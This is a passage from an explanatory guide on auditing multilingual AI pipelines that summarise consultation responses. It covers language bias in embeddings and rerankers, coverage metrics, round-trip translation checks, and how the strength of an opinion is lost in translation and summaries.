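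Some of these problems have partial remedies. Kim and colleagues identified the components of an embedding that were active for almost every text in a language, then removed them. For Chinese questions, the number of relevant passages in the top 20 rose from under 3 to almost 7, but Russian questions barely improved. The method depends on correctly identifying the language of each text. *Claim2Vec* (2026) instead trained an embedding model further on claims from fact-checkers. This helped mixed-language groups most, but the results still varied by language. Translating everything before grouping would remove much of the language signal, but could introduce translation errors.

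If a community group submits a long comment in Swahili and English, its embedding may also mostly reflect the English part. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and measured how well its embedding reflected each article. The first article had the most influence, but English articles remained well represented even when they came later. Embedding each paragraph of the comment separately would avoid this problem.

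### Choosing which statements count

Before summarising, a pipeline may use a reranker, a model that sorts texts by relevance to a query, and pass on only the top results. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that multilingual rerankers favour texts in English and in the language of the query. With one popular reranker, about 60% of the selected documents were in one of those two languages. If the ministry writes its query in English, both preferences favour English texts.

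Quotas can reduce this effect. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) tested searches over a collection of Arabic and English documents. Taking ten passages from each language, instead of the top 20 overall, improved accuracy by 3–5% with one embedding model and about 20% with another. Equal quotas would make little sense for the ministry, because they would give a quarter of the places to the 50 Tagalog speakers. Proportional quotas would give English 28 of 40 places, Spanish 8, Swahili 3 and Tagalog 1.

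### Logging what survives

The simplest way to trace a loss is to give each statement an identifier and record, language by language, how many are still present after each stage. The ministry's log might look like this, with the percentage of statements that survived from the row above:

| Checkpoint | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,400 | 150 |
| Language tag assigned | 1,393 (99.5%) | 147 (98.0%) |
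| Full text passed on | 1,386 (99.5%) | 144 (98.0%) |
| Readable label | 1,379 (99.5%) | 141 (97.9%) |
| Placed in a theme | 1,241 (90.0%) | 99 (70.2%) |
| Theme included in the summary | 1,117 (90.0%) | 87 (87.9%) |

80% of the English statements and 58% of the Swahili ones reach the summary. The biggest difference is at the grouping stage, so the auditor should look there first.

Swahili speakers may have raised more unusual points that fit no theme, so the log alone does not prove that the grouping is unfair. To rule this out, the auditor can run the parallel set through the grouping stage and check whether the Swahili versions are dropped more often than the English ones. The log also records only whether a statement is present, so a mistranslated statement with a readable label passes every checkpoint.

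Counting becomes harder once the output is prose. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, use a measure that an auditor could adapt. A model estimates how likely it is that each sentence of the summary follows from a given statement, and the average over all the sentences is the statement's coverage. For each group *k*, the auditor takes the group's average coverage minus the average for all statements, *c<sub>k</sub>*. With *K* groups, the measure is:

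Equal Coverage = (|*c*<sub>1</sub>| + |*c*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*c<sub>K</sub>*|) ÷ *K*

A score of zero means the summary covers all groups equally. Suppose the ministry's values are +0.015 for English, −0.02 for Spanish, −0.06 for Swahili and −0.08 for Tagalog. The score is 0.044, but the four separate values are more useful because the formula drops the signs, so the score doesn't show which groups lost coverage.

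A related measure, Coverage Parity, pools the differences from many summaries before averaging. A gain for Swahili in one theme can then cancel a loss in another, but losses that recur across themes still show up in the average. Li and colleagues applied both measures to groups with different sentiments, ideologies or stances, not to languages. An auditor would have to check that the model estimating coverage works equally well on Swahili text. Running it on English translations would be easier but would miss anything the translation had already lost.

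### Replacing one stage with a human reference

An auditor can also replace one stage's output with a version that a person produced or corrected, run the remaining stages as usual and see whether the final result improves. The Telugu quiz study illustrates this method, because it has human transcripts and translations of all 2,001 questions. The table gives the average score, from 1 to 5, of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. The machine transcripts and translations come from one pair of systems, both based on Meta's Seamless models.

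| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human transcript in Telugu | 3.63 |
| Human translation into English | 3.52 |
| Machine transcript in Telugu | 3.40 |
| Machine translation of the human transcript | 2.74 |
| Machine translation of the machine transcript | 2.51 |

Machine transcription alone loses 0.23 points and machine translation alone loses 0.89. Together they lose 1.12, exactly the sum of the two. For this pair of systems, a better translator would help much more than a better transcriber. With a weaker transcriber and the same translator, the separate losses add up to 1.43 points but the combined loss is only 1.19, probably because the two stages damaged some of the same questions.

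Gains and losses on individual answers also partly cancel out in the average. Replacing the Telugu text with the human translation lowered the average score by only 0.11, but 18.8% of the answers got worse and 16.5% got better. The effect of a stage also depends on the model that follows it. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, scored 2.01 on the human Telugu transcripts and 2.28 on the machine translations that lowered Gemini's score.

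Gemini both wrote and graded these answers. On a sample of 400 answers, its grades closely followed those of native speakers, but it scored poor answers too high and good ones too low. That tends to shrink the measured differences, so the real losses may be larger.

A human reference doesn't always improve the result. *MUDIDI* (2026) tested a system that digitises printed dictionaries, replacing model-generated rules for reading the entries with rules that people had checked. The average score for five dictionaries rose from 0.88 to 0.92, but the scores for two of them fell. Changes this small could be due to chance, so an auditor should repeat each run several times.

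The ministry would naturally start with translation. In the earlier example, 30 of 200 Swahili items changed label, compared with 12 reworded English ones. If replacing the machine translations with human ones reduced the 30 to 14, most of the excess would be gone, and a better translator would be worth paying for. If the number fell only to 28, the auditor should look at labelling. Either way, the test shows where a repair would work, which may differ from where the fault lies. A machine translation might be adequate for a human reader but contain a phrase that causes the labelling model to mislabel the item.

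### An audit at three stages

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) is a stage-by-stage audit of MTikGuard, a system that decides whether TikTok videos are safe for children. MTikGuard transcribes the speech, extracts any on-screen text, joins the two and keeps the first 64 word pieces. One model then encodes the text, another encodes the video, and a final layer combines the two encodings to choose a label. The original processed data were not public, so Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the system from its published description and code.

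They tested it on 790 clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 for which the software couldn't identify a language. They kept the last group in the analysis, since dropping it might have hidden unequal treatment.

At the input stage, the median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text after the cut, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip. This difference was narrowly significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.042). The share of clips that lost any text was similar, at 66.8% for Vietnamese and 62.0% for English.

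Subasi and Chudziak attribute the difference to the tokenizer, which produced 6.9% more word pieces per character for Vietnamese. That increase seems too small to explain the difference. If the texts in the clips had been equally long, it would have lowered the median from 76.2% to about 71%, not to 57.4%. The Vietnamese texts were probably longer as well. The study found no significant difference in length, but that doesn't show the lengths were the same.

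At the encoding stage, a simple classifier trained to predict a clip's language group from the system's internal representation of the text scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 when the group labels were shuffled. It did no better than chance when using the representation of the video. The text encoding unsurprisingly contains information about language, but this result doesn't show that the system used that information to treat the groups differently.

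The final decisions did not differ detectably between language groups. The system wrongly flagged 14 of 142 safe Vietnamese clips (9.9%), 4 of 46 English ones (8.7%) and 2 of 12 in the unidentified group (16.7%). The largest gap, 8 percentage points between the unidentified group and English, depends on only two flagged clips out of 12. In a simulation, the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Differences in the share of harmful clips that the system missed were not significant either.

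Subasi and Chudziak also removed one type of input at a time. Removing either the speech or the on-screen text did not change the gap in wrongly flagged clips. Removing the video eliminated the gap, but only because the system then flagged every clip.

The decisions therefore show no detectable gap either because the system handles shortened text well, or because the shortening harms Vietnamese speakers but the sample is too small to reveal it. Retraining the system with a higher limit and comparing the decisions would help settle this, but the study did not do so.

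In opinion pipelines, early stages can be checked on a larger sample than later ones. The ministry can measure text length, truncation and grouping for all 50 Tagalog statements, but it can measure how often the pipeline misreads opposition only for the Tagalog speakers who oppose the plan, and there may be 12 of them. Early stages can also be easy to fix, since raising a text limit takes much less work than retraining a model.

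The result about the 64-piece limit may not carry over, because many consultation answers are shorter than that. The Vietnamese and English clips also differed in content, so the audit could not fully separate language from subject matter. Parallel audit items would separate the two, and the ministry could write as many Tagalog tests for the final stage as it wanted.

### Summaries of the European Parliament

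The study of European Parliament debates by Cunningham and colleagues examines the summarising stage in the most detail. It covers 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006, a period the team chose because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarised every debate in English: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B. Each model used four methods to summarise both the original multilingual transcript and the official English version, which produced 2,000 summaries in total.

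To produce the speaker-by-speaker scores, another model, Qwen3, extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker. Three experts checked a sample of 30 extractions and judged 96% of them accurate. In the toy debate about doughnuts, ROUGE-2, an older measure that counts shared word pairs, penalised paraphrase even more heavily than BERTScore did. It gave the summary with reversed positions 0.58 and the accurate paraphrase 0.07.

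Most models neglected speakers in the middle of a debate, and the two smallest often left them out completely. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix this, but summarising each speech separately before combining the results helped. In Li and colleagues' experiments on product reviews and tweets, prompting for fairness made coverage more equal but badly damaged the quality of one model's summaries.

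However, separate summaries did little to help speakers of languages other than English. The two Claude models represented these speakers less faithfully than English speakers, whichever method the models used. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no language gap for speeches in the middle of a debate, but only because they represented almost everyone there very badly. An auditor who checked only whether scores were equal across languages might have approved the worst models.

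The penalty for smaller languages remained even with the official English translations, which may have lost information when they passed through an intermediate language. But Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that multilingual embedding models have limitations in smaller languages, and this affects the scoring. The scoring software compared the English text extracted from a summary with the speech in its original language, so it had to match English with Hungarian for a Hungarian speaker but didn't have to match across languages for an English speaker.

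A perfect summary of a Hungarian speech could therefore score lower than a perfect summary of an English one. This would produce a penalty whether the model worked from the original or the translation, which is the pattern the study found. Information lost in the official translations can explain the penalty only for summaries made from those translations. The penalty for summaries made from the original speeches would need another explanation, such as the models' weaker grasp of smaller languages. The scoring explanation is simpler, though both could be true.

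Other evidence casts doubt on the scoring. In the Telugu study, a multilingual embedding-based measure correlated at only 0.36 with native speakers' ratings. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) notes that researchers have studied measures of summary quality extensively in English but much less in other languages. On the benchmark that *Mind the Gap... or Not?* re-examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro originally scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French. After corrections to the translated questions and the answer extraction, it scored 99.6% and 98.8%.

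The parliamentary data would allow a better test. Researchers could score the summaries made from the official English transcripts against those same transcripts, so that neither cross-language scoring nor losses in the official translation could lower the result. If the penalty remained, the summarising models would be the likelier cause, although translated speeches may also differ in style. If it disappeared, bilingual readers could compare a sample of the translations with the original speeches to see how much the translations had lost. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that smaller languages score lower, but weaker evidence that the summaries treat their speakers worse.

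### Small groups and unusual opinions

A small language group might also lose weight simply because it is small. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* allows a partial test of this. It collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the United States. A specially trained model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the summaries represented each opinion.

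People who thought they were in the minority received lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used embeddings to identify unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. These differences are not trivial, since the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart in overall score. The scoring model's correlation with human judgments was only about 0.48, but it agreed with people better than the general-purpose models did.

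The researchers also formed random groups of the same size as the group with unusual opinions. Their scores differed from everyone else's by only 0.001 to 0.002, so belonging to a small group is not enough to lower a person's score. The lower scores come from having an unusual opinion, or perhaps from expressing it hesitantly, as many of the people who saw themselves as a minority did.

That is partly reassuring for the 50 Tagalog speakers. If their opinions resemble those of the English speakers and the earlier stages work well, the summary should represent them about equally. But people who share a language often share circumstances, such as migration or living in a region with few clinics, that give them different concerns. And if the pipeline groups statements by language, or translates Tagalog awkwardly, a common opinion may look unusual by the time it reaches the summariser. The study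 did not compare languages, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The ministry could test this with two kinds of audit item: opinions that are common in the consultation and opinions that are rare. The auditor adds the English versions to one copy of the data and the Tagalog versions to another, then compares how well the summaries cover them. If rare opinions are covered equally poorly in both languages, the summariser underrepresents minority views in general. If common opinions are covered less well in Tagalog than in English, the language is causing the loss.

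## Translating back as a check

Human translations can show how much damage the translation stage does, but the ministry can afford them only for a few hundred audit items, and live statements arrive without a correct translation. The round-trip check is a cheap substitute. The auditor translates the English version of a statement back into the original language, by machine or with a second translator, and compares the result with what the participant wrote. If the meanings differ, there was an error in the translation into English or in the translation back.

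### A method made for questionnaires

Survey researchers call this check back-translation and use it on questionnaires. One person translates the English into the other language, a second who has not seen the original translates it back, and the investigator compares the two English texts. The psychologist Richard Brislin made the method widely known, though he was not the first to try it. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin (1970) worked with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam who spoke ten languages between them. They translated six short essays from English or back into it.

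Brislin warned that a back-translation could match the original even when the translation was bad. Coulthard (2013) lists Brislin's three reasons in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*. Both translators may habitually pair words that aren't equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend". The second translator may work out what a poor translation was meant to say. Or the first may keep the English grammar, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless for people who speak only the other language. Brislin therefore used other tests, such as asking people to follow translated instructions, but later procedures rarely include that test.

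Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, has since tested the method on records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people repeated the comparison between the originals and the back-translations, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers' direct checks of the translations showed that back-translation had uncovered some problems but missed many others, and had raised quite a few false alarms.

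Coulthard, a medical translator who argues for abandoning back-translation, had two expert translators work on a health questionnaire. A back-translation of one draft revealed no new problems and missed many that the translators had already discussed. In a second trial, one translator did poor work and the result was unacceptable, so the case for dropping the check depends on having good translators. Behr and Hanke (2019) object more narrowly that back-translation is a problem especially when it is the only quality check.

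### Comparing in the participant's language

According to Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg's *Questionnaires in Translation*, the questionnaire in international surveys is often in English and final before translation begins. If it is translated into Swahili and back, a researcher who reads only English can compare the original with the back-translation. Participants' statements are translated in the opposite direction. Behr (2015) describes this for open-ended survey answers, which a team has to translate into a common language if it can't read them. When a Swahili statement is translated and then translated back, both texts to be compared are in Swahili, so the check needs a person or a model that reads Swahili.

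A round trip that starts from the English translation can miss errors the pipeline has already made. Suppose the pipeline has turned *No me opongo* ("I do not object") into "I oppose it". An auditor who translates "I oppose it" into Spanish and back will probably get "I oppose it" again, so the two English texts will match despite the error. The auditor would find the error by translating "I oppose it" into Spanish once and comparing the result, *Me opongo*, with the participant's own words.

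Round trips from English are useful for testing translation models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, and judge models from three companies compare the two English texts. The benchmark needs neither reference translations nor a judge that understands the other language better than the model under test. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of a large archive of web text. Tagalog is in the group with the fewest resources despite having roughly 80 million speakers, because much of the Philippine internet is in English.

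The ministry could use results like these to choose a translator, but not to find which of its 50 Tagalog statements were mistranslated. The results also combine translation into Tagalog with translation out of it, while the pipeline only translates out of Tagalog.

### Four possible outcomes

A round trip can fail in either direction, so there are four possible outcomes. The table illustrates them with invented Spanish answers.

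| Outcome | Participant wrote | English translation | Translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation returns intact | *No me opongo* | "I do not object" | *No me opongo* |
| Bad translation exposed | *No me opongo* | "I oppose it" | *Me opongo* |
| Bad translation repaired | *Me da igual* ("I don't mind") | "It gives me equal" | *Me da igual* |
| Good translation spoiled | *A favor, con reservas* | "In favour, with reservations" | *A favor, con reservaciones* ("with bookings") |

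The case in the third row is the most harmful for the ministry, because the labelling model receives a nonsensical English sentence while the check shows a perfect match. The case in the fourth row only wastes a reviewer's time.

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives examples showing that translating back can hide a bad translation or make a good one look bad. An online translator turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, *melharuco para o tat*, and then back into "tit for tat". It also translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, which came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

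Those systems were crude. Today's models are much better at producing sensible text from poor input, which may make repairs more common. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested this with farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. Software planted thousands of errors in the human translations, for instance by changing a number, removing "not" or weakening "must" to "should". A small language model then translated the altered texts into English for comparison with the English manual.

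Before any special training, the model's English translations revealed 87% of the planted errors, excluding deleted conditions, which the study could not score reliably. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, its translations revealed only 67%. For weakened obligations, the figure fell from 94% to 30%. In one case, an Estonian sentence had been altered to say that used oil "should" be collected, but the model translated it with "must", as in the original manual.

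Meanwhile, the model's score on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. In training, the model had learned to write what manuals usually contain, which raises its quality score but makes it unreliable as a check. The study used one small model and one manufacturer's texts, so the percentages won't apply to consultations. But a contractor who trained a back-translator on earlier consultation answers could have the same problem, and a better quality score would not reveal it.

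### What a flag is worth

Suppose a consultation receives 1,000 statements in one language and the pipeline mistranslates 100 of them. The round-trip check flags 60 of the 100. It also flags 45 of the 900 good translations, for a total of 105 flags:

errors caught = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%  flags that are right = 60 ÷ 105 ≈ 57%

The other 40 errors are among the 895 statements that passed, so a statement that passes still has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the check.

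These results depend heavily on how common errors are. Throughout the table, the check catches 60% of errors and flags 5% of good translations, and only the number of errors per 1,000 statements changes.

| Errors | Errors flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right | Passed statements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 84% | 15.3% |

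If the first row were Spanish and the last Tagalog, a pass would mean something very different for the two languages. The flags would also understate the gap, because Tagalog would have 15 times as many errors as Spanish but only 3.5 times as many flags (215 against 61).

An auditor can correct for this when the check's accuracy is known. If *f* is the share of statements flagged, *c* the share of errors the check catches and *a* the share of good translations it flags, then:

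error rate = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

For the original example this gives (10.5% − 5%) ÷ (60% − 5%) = 10%, the true rate. The auditor has to measure *c* and *a* separately for each language, by having bilingual readers check a sample of both flagged and unflagged statements. Using the Spanish values for Tagalog would assume that the check works equally well in both languages, which is part of what the audit is meant to test.

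### Whole systems and single sentences

Somers tested whether a round trip could at least show which translation system was best. Five free online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back. Somers then compared each forward translation with a human translation and each returned text with the original. With BLEU, a measure that counts matching sequences of words, the forward and round-trip scores had practically no correlation (−0.04). With the F-score, another measure of word matches, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered much too low to be useful.

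In a second experiment, with three easy texts and three hard ones, the correlations were −0.31 and 0.59. The BLEU scores of the forward translations showed clearly which texts were easy, while the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. Somers attributes this to the systems translating difficult sentences word by word, so that much of the original vocabulary came back even if the translation was poor.

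Both measures reward matching words even in scrambled sentences, and Somers wanted to repeat the work with human ratings. Aiken (2010) quotes several earlier critics of the method, including van Zaanen and Zwarts, who rejected it in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation* even when the translation was split between several systems. But according to Burkert and colleagues, Aiken and Park found that round-trip quality correlated with one-way quality when people did the rating.

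Scores based on meaning instead of shared words also do better, at least for whole systems. Oksanen reports that a study of round trips by Moon, Cho and Park (2020) found that such scores agreed well with human ratings of systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) sent paragraphs through three round trips in a row and measured how similar the embeddings of the first and last versions were. The resulting scores correlated above 0.7 with the ranking of models at a 2024 translation competition. That ranking was itself automatic, and the comparison involved only a handful of models.

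Average scores over many sentences can be informative even when individual scores are not, because the errors that translating back repairs and the errors it introduces partly cancel out. A ministry choosing between two translators needs only the average, but to find the mistranslated statements among 1,000 it needs the individual scores, which are less reliable.

### Finding bad translations of Pali

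The best numbers on individual passages come from a study of Theravada Buddhist scriptures. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English. GPT-5.5 then translated a sample of 3,000 translations back into Pali, and software compared the results with the originals. The passages start in a language with few digital resources and are translated into English and back for comparison, as the ministry's Swahili statements would be.

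Metzger deliberately filled the sample with passages likely to contain errors. A panel of three models, which could also see a human translation, found major errors in 207 of the 3,000 passages. The round-trip score had an AUC of 0.824, meaning that a randomly chosen passage with a major error was scored as riskier than one without in about 82% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

A reviewer who read the riskiest 20% of the sample would find 139 of the 207 major errors (67.1%), compared with about 41 in a random 20%. Still, only 23.2% of the selected passages had a major error.

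On ordinary material that share would probably be much lower. Metzger estimates that major errors affect 2.9% of all translations, compared with 6.9% of the sample. The difference also affects another score in the study, which combined how unusual the Pali wording was with how far a translation differed from those of the other two models. Of the passages selected with this score, 24.5% had major errors in the sample, but only an estimated 8.9% would in the full collection.

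This other score was also as good as the round trip. It found 147 major errors in the sample, and the round trip had also found 128 of them. Combining the two raised the share of errors caught only from 71.0% to 72.5%. If the ministry already runs several translators, it may be able to compare their outputs instead of doing a round trip.

Scoring the translations directly worked far better. Three strong models read each Pali passage with its English translation and scored the translation's quality. The lowest-scoring 20% contained 94.7% of the major errors, and the AUC was 0.970. The same three models were on the panel that decided what counted as an error, so some of that agreement may be circular. When Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand, the AUC against those labels was still 0.924. With weaker models, similar in strength to the translators, the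 AUC fell to 0.789. The round-trip result has a related problem, because GPT-5.5 both translated the passages back and was on the panel.

Oksanen's study also compared the two approaches. A version of the small model trained to read the English and the translation side by side detected 90% of the planted errors, again excluding deleted conditions. The untrained back-translator revealed 87%, but its output led to alerts on 24% of the unaltered texts, compared with 3% for the trained checker. Oksanen examined 20 of the trained checker's alerts on unaltered Finnish texts and found that 19 concerned good translations, often because the checker had misread a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation.

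### Showing people the back-translation

Several studies have tested whether a back-translation helps people who can't read the translation itself. Oksanen summarises the main ones:

- Zouhar and colleagues (2021) found, with 52 users, that seeing a back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not make the translations better.
- Mehandru and colleagues (2023) worked with physicians. Back-translation revealed a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.
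- Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers to decide whether Spanish translations were good enough to share. Of the four aids tested, back-translation improved their decisions most. It also led to less over-reliance than explanations written by a language model (7.2% against 13.3%).

The results are less contradictory than they look. The physicians and the English speakers had to judge a finished translation, and a back-translation gave them evidence they otherwise lacked. Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final translations, and someone who can't read the language can notice a fault without knowing how to fix it.

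In all three cases the back-translation was useful because the reader knew what the original was meant to convey. In a consultation, the participant has that knowledge. The ministry's web form could translate a Swahili answer into English and back, show the participant the result and ask whether it is what they meant. A participant who said no could rephrase the answer before it went to any later stage. Translation errors that the back-translation repaired would still get through, and the rise in confidence that Zouhar and colleagues found suggests that participants might approve too readily. No study cited here has tested this in a consultation.

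### Ways of comparing the two texts

The accuracy of a round-trip check also depends on how the auditor compares the original and returned texts. Metzger's main measure, chrF, counts the short character sequences that the two texts share. It takes little compute and needs no model that understands the language, but it compares spelling rather than meaning. In Swahili, *Nakubali* means "I agree" and *Sikubali* means "I do not agree", but they differ only in their first two letters, so chrF could miss the reversal. The Spanish phrases *Estoy de acuerdo* and *Me parece bien* can both express agreement but share very few sequences, so chrF would wrongly flag a faithful paraphrase as an error.

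Comparing embeddings solves much of the paraphrase problem, but opposite opinions on the same subject can still have similar embeddings, because most of their content is the same. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because some models give nearly all pairs of texts high similarity scores, as one did in the Sri Lankan study. An auditor would have to set any cut-off for flagging separately for each language.

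Entailment models are better suited to spotting contradictions because they estimate whether one text follows from another. The auditor has to run them in both directions. Suppose the Swahili statement about clinics came back without the part about the doctor having the last word. The rest would still follow from the original, so a test in that direction alone could pass it. Only testing whether the original follows from the returned text would show the loss. Both tests require a model that is good at Swahili, and the model's errors would look like translation errors.

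A general-purpose judge model can weigh all of this at once and explain its decision, but it may overlook small differences. Oksanen tried one on English texts. It treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning, and it agreed with Oksanen's comparison by hand on only 44% of the weakened obligations. The other half of M-GATE, a grammar test, suggests that judging text in other languages is harder still. Most models did little better than chance at spotting ungrammatical sentences in 30 languages, and they tended to accept faulty text. Linguists had selected especially difficult sentences, so the results exaggerate the problem for everyday language, but a model that overlooks a wrong Swahili prefix could also miss a reversed opinion.

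A human reader who speaks the language will usually recognise both a paraphrase and a reversal, though Behr's results show that readers disagree about what counts as a flaw. None of these methods can detect a repaired error, because the two texts being compared match. If the reader also knows English, there is little reason to give them the back-translation, since they can check the English translation directly.

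### Choosing what people review

A round-trip check can help a small team decide what to read first. In the example with 1,000 statements, a bilingual reviewer who reads the 105 flagged ones finds 60 errors, while one who reads 105 at random finds about 10. The team still couldn't report that the other 895 are correct, because 40 of them contain errors.

The reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the statements that passed. If 5 out of 100 are wrong, the best estimate is that about 45 of the 895 are, but the true number could plausibly be from about 15 to 100. For the ministry's 150 Swahili and 50 Tagalog statements, it would be simpler to skip the round trip and have bilingual readers check every translation.

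## Whether the strength of an opinion survives

A translation or summary can preserve which side someone takes but change the stance strength, which is how firmly they support or oppose something. If a Spanish speaker writes that they will never accept the ministry's plan and their comment is summarized as "have concerns", the label "oppose" is still correct, but an official reading the summary would think the objection was mild.

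### What makes a statement strong or weak

Languages express strength with different devices, and some of them have no direct equivalent in English.

| Device | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs | "A doctor must decide" or "A doctor could decide" | Separates a demand from a suggestion |
| Hedges | "Perhaps", "I suppose" | Commits the speaker less firmly |
| Intensifiers | Spanish *Estoy totalmente en contra*, "I am totally against it" | Strengthens the opinion |
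| Evidential markers | Turkish *Klinik kapandı*, "The clinic closed", or *Klinik kapanmış*, "The clinic has apparently closed" | Shows how the speaker knows |
| Honorifics | Japanese verb forms | Express respect and social distance |

As *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) explains, evidential markers show whether a speaker witnessed an event, inferred it or heard about it from someone else. A translator who drops the marker makes a secondhand report about a clinic read like an eyewitness account. English has no grammatical equivalent for Japanese honorifics, according to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), so a translator has to leave the respect out or express it in other words. "I would humbly suggest" keeps the respect but can make a firm objection sound tentative.

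The hardest cases for a pipeline are polite or indirect forms whose literal meaning differs from the speaker's opinion. In Hindi, someone who receives an invitation may answer *dekhte hain, try karungi*, "let's see, I'll try". Native speakers understand this as a refusal, but language models evaluated on *VakyArth*, a test of implied meaning in four Indian languages (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), predicted that the speaker would come. In Japanese, *chotto...*, literally "a little", can be a polite refusal, which the translation alone does not show (*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, 2026). Irony can also hide criticism. In a Punjabi example from *VakyArth*, an aunt greets a latecomer with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", and all five models took it for a warm welcome.

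A pipeline can't treat every indirect answer as a refusal. *We Politely Insist* (2025) is about taarof, a Persian code of ritual politeness in which a person may turn down an offer once before accepting it. According to *LQM* (2026), a scheme for classifying translation errors, the Arabic phrase *in sha' Allah*, literally "God willing", can mean "maybe" or "hopefully" depending on its use.

When the models in VakyArth made mistakes, they tended to choose the literal meaning. On multiple-choice questions with an identifiable literal option, that option made up 59.1% of the wrong answers, compared with 33.3% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. In another task, the models classified whether a second statement followed from the first. When the two contradicted each other, the models labeled the second as following from the first 53.8% of the time and as a contradiction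 only 23.1% of the time.

The researchers wrote all 578 items to be difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would misread an ordinary comment. The test also has no English version, so it can't show whether the models would have understood English irony any better.

### How lost strength distorts a count

A pipeline can make a strong view look weaker or a tentative one look firmer. For example, a summary might say that a participant who said *No lo aceptaré jamás* ("I will never accept it") "raised some questions", or the pipeline might file *Supongo que podría aceptarlo* ("I suppose I could accept it") under "support" without recording the hesitation.

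Together, the two errors can create a majority. Suppose the 150 Swahili speakers in the ministry's consultation are evenly divided, and the pipeline classifies 15 politely worded objections as "unclear" and 10 hesitant answers as "support".

| | Oppose | Unclear | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the participants meant | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| After flattening 15 objections | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| After also hardening 10 hesitant answers | 45 | 35 | 70 |

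The ministry would see 70 people in favour and 45 against, although the pipeline never classified an opponent as a supporter or vice versa.

If the pipeline instead rates each statement on a five-point scale, the average can hide the loss. Suppose it moves every strong opinion one step towards the middle:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly oppose | 45 | 0 |
| 2, oppose | 15 | 60 |
| 3, neither | 30 | 30 |
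| 4, support | 15 | 60 |
| 5, strongly support | 45 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.61 | 0.89 |

The average and the totals for and against are unchanged, but the record no longer shows that 90 people had strong opinions, and a divided community now looks mildly interested. Only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings are spread, shows the change. The ministry might reasonably go ahead with a plan that 60 people mildly dislike but reconsider one that 45 of them would refuse to accept.

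### Experiments on translation

Much of the research on this question measures emotion, which is related to stance strength but distinct from it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) had three small language models translate 7,386 English Reddit comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and back. A classifier then identified which of 22 emotions each comment expressed. Its F1 score was only 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points lower on the back-translated comments than on the originals. Asking the models to preserve "emotions, tone, and intensity" changed the wording of 27.5% to 71% of the back-translations but hardly affected the score.

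That is fairly reassuring about the kind of emotion but less so about its degree, because a comment can go from very angry to slightly angry and keep its label. The comments also began in English, and translating them back may have repaired some of the losses.

Language models preserved the strength of passages less well in a study of literary translation from English into Italian. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) used an Italian dictionary of emotion words to find the 20 most intense sentences in a human translation of part of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model each came close to that intensity in fewer than half of them. (The paper's counts and percentages disagree, but both are below half.) These models are old, and a good translation can use different emotion words from the published one.

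The same researchers also found that when two smaller systems translated a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English, the translations contained more emotion words than the originals. Translation therefore doesn't always weaken emotional language, and an auditor has to measure the direction of the shift for each system and language.

Translation can change modal verbs too. Oksanen's trained model, for example, turned "should" into "must" in farm manuals. In a consultation, the same tendency could make an unusually firm or hesitant answer sound typical.

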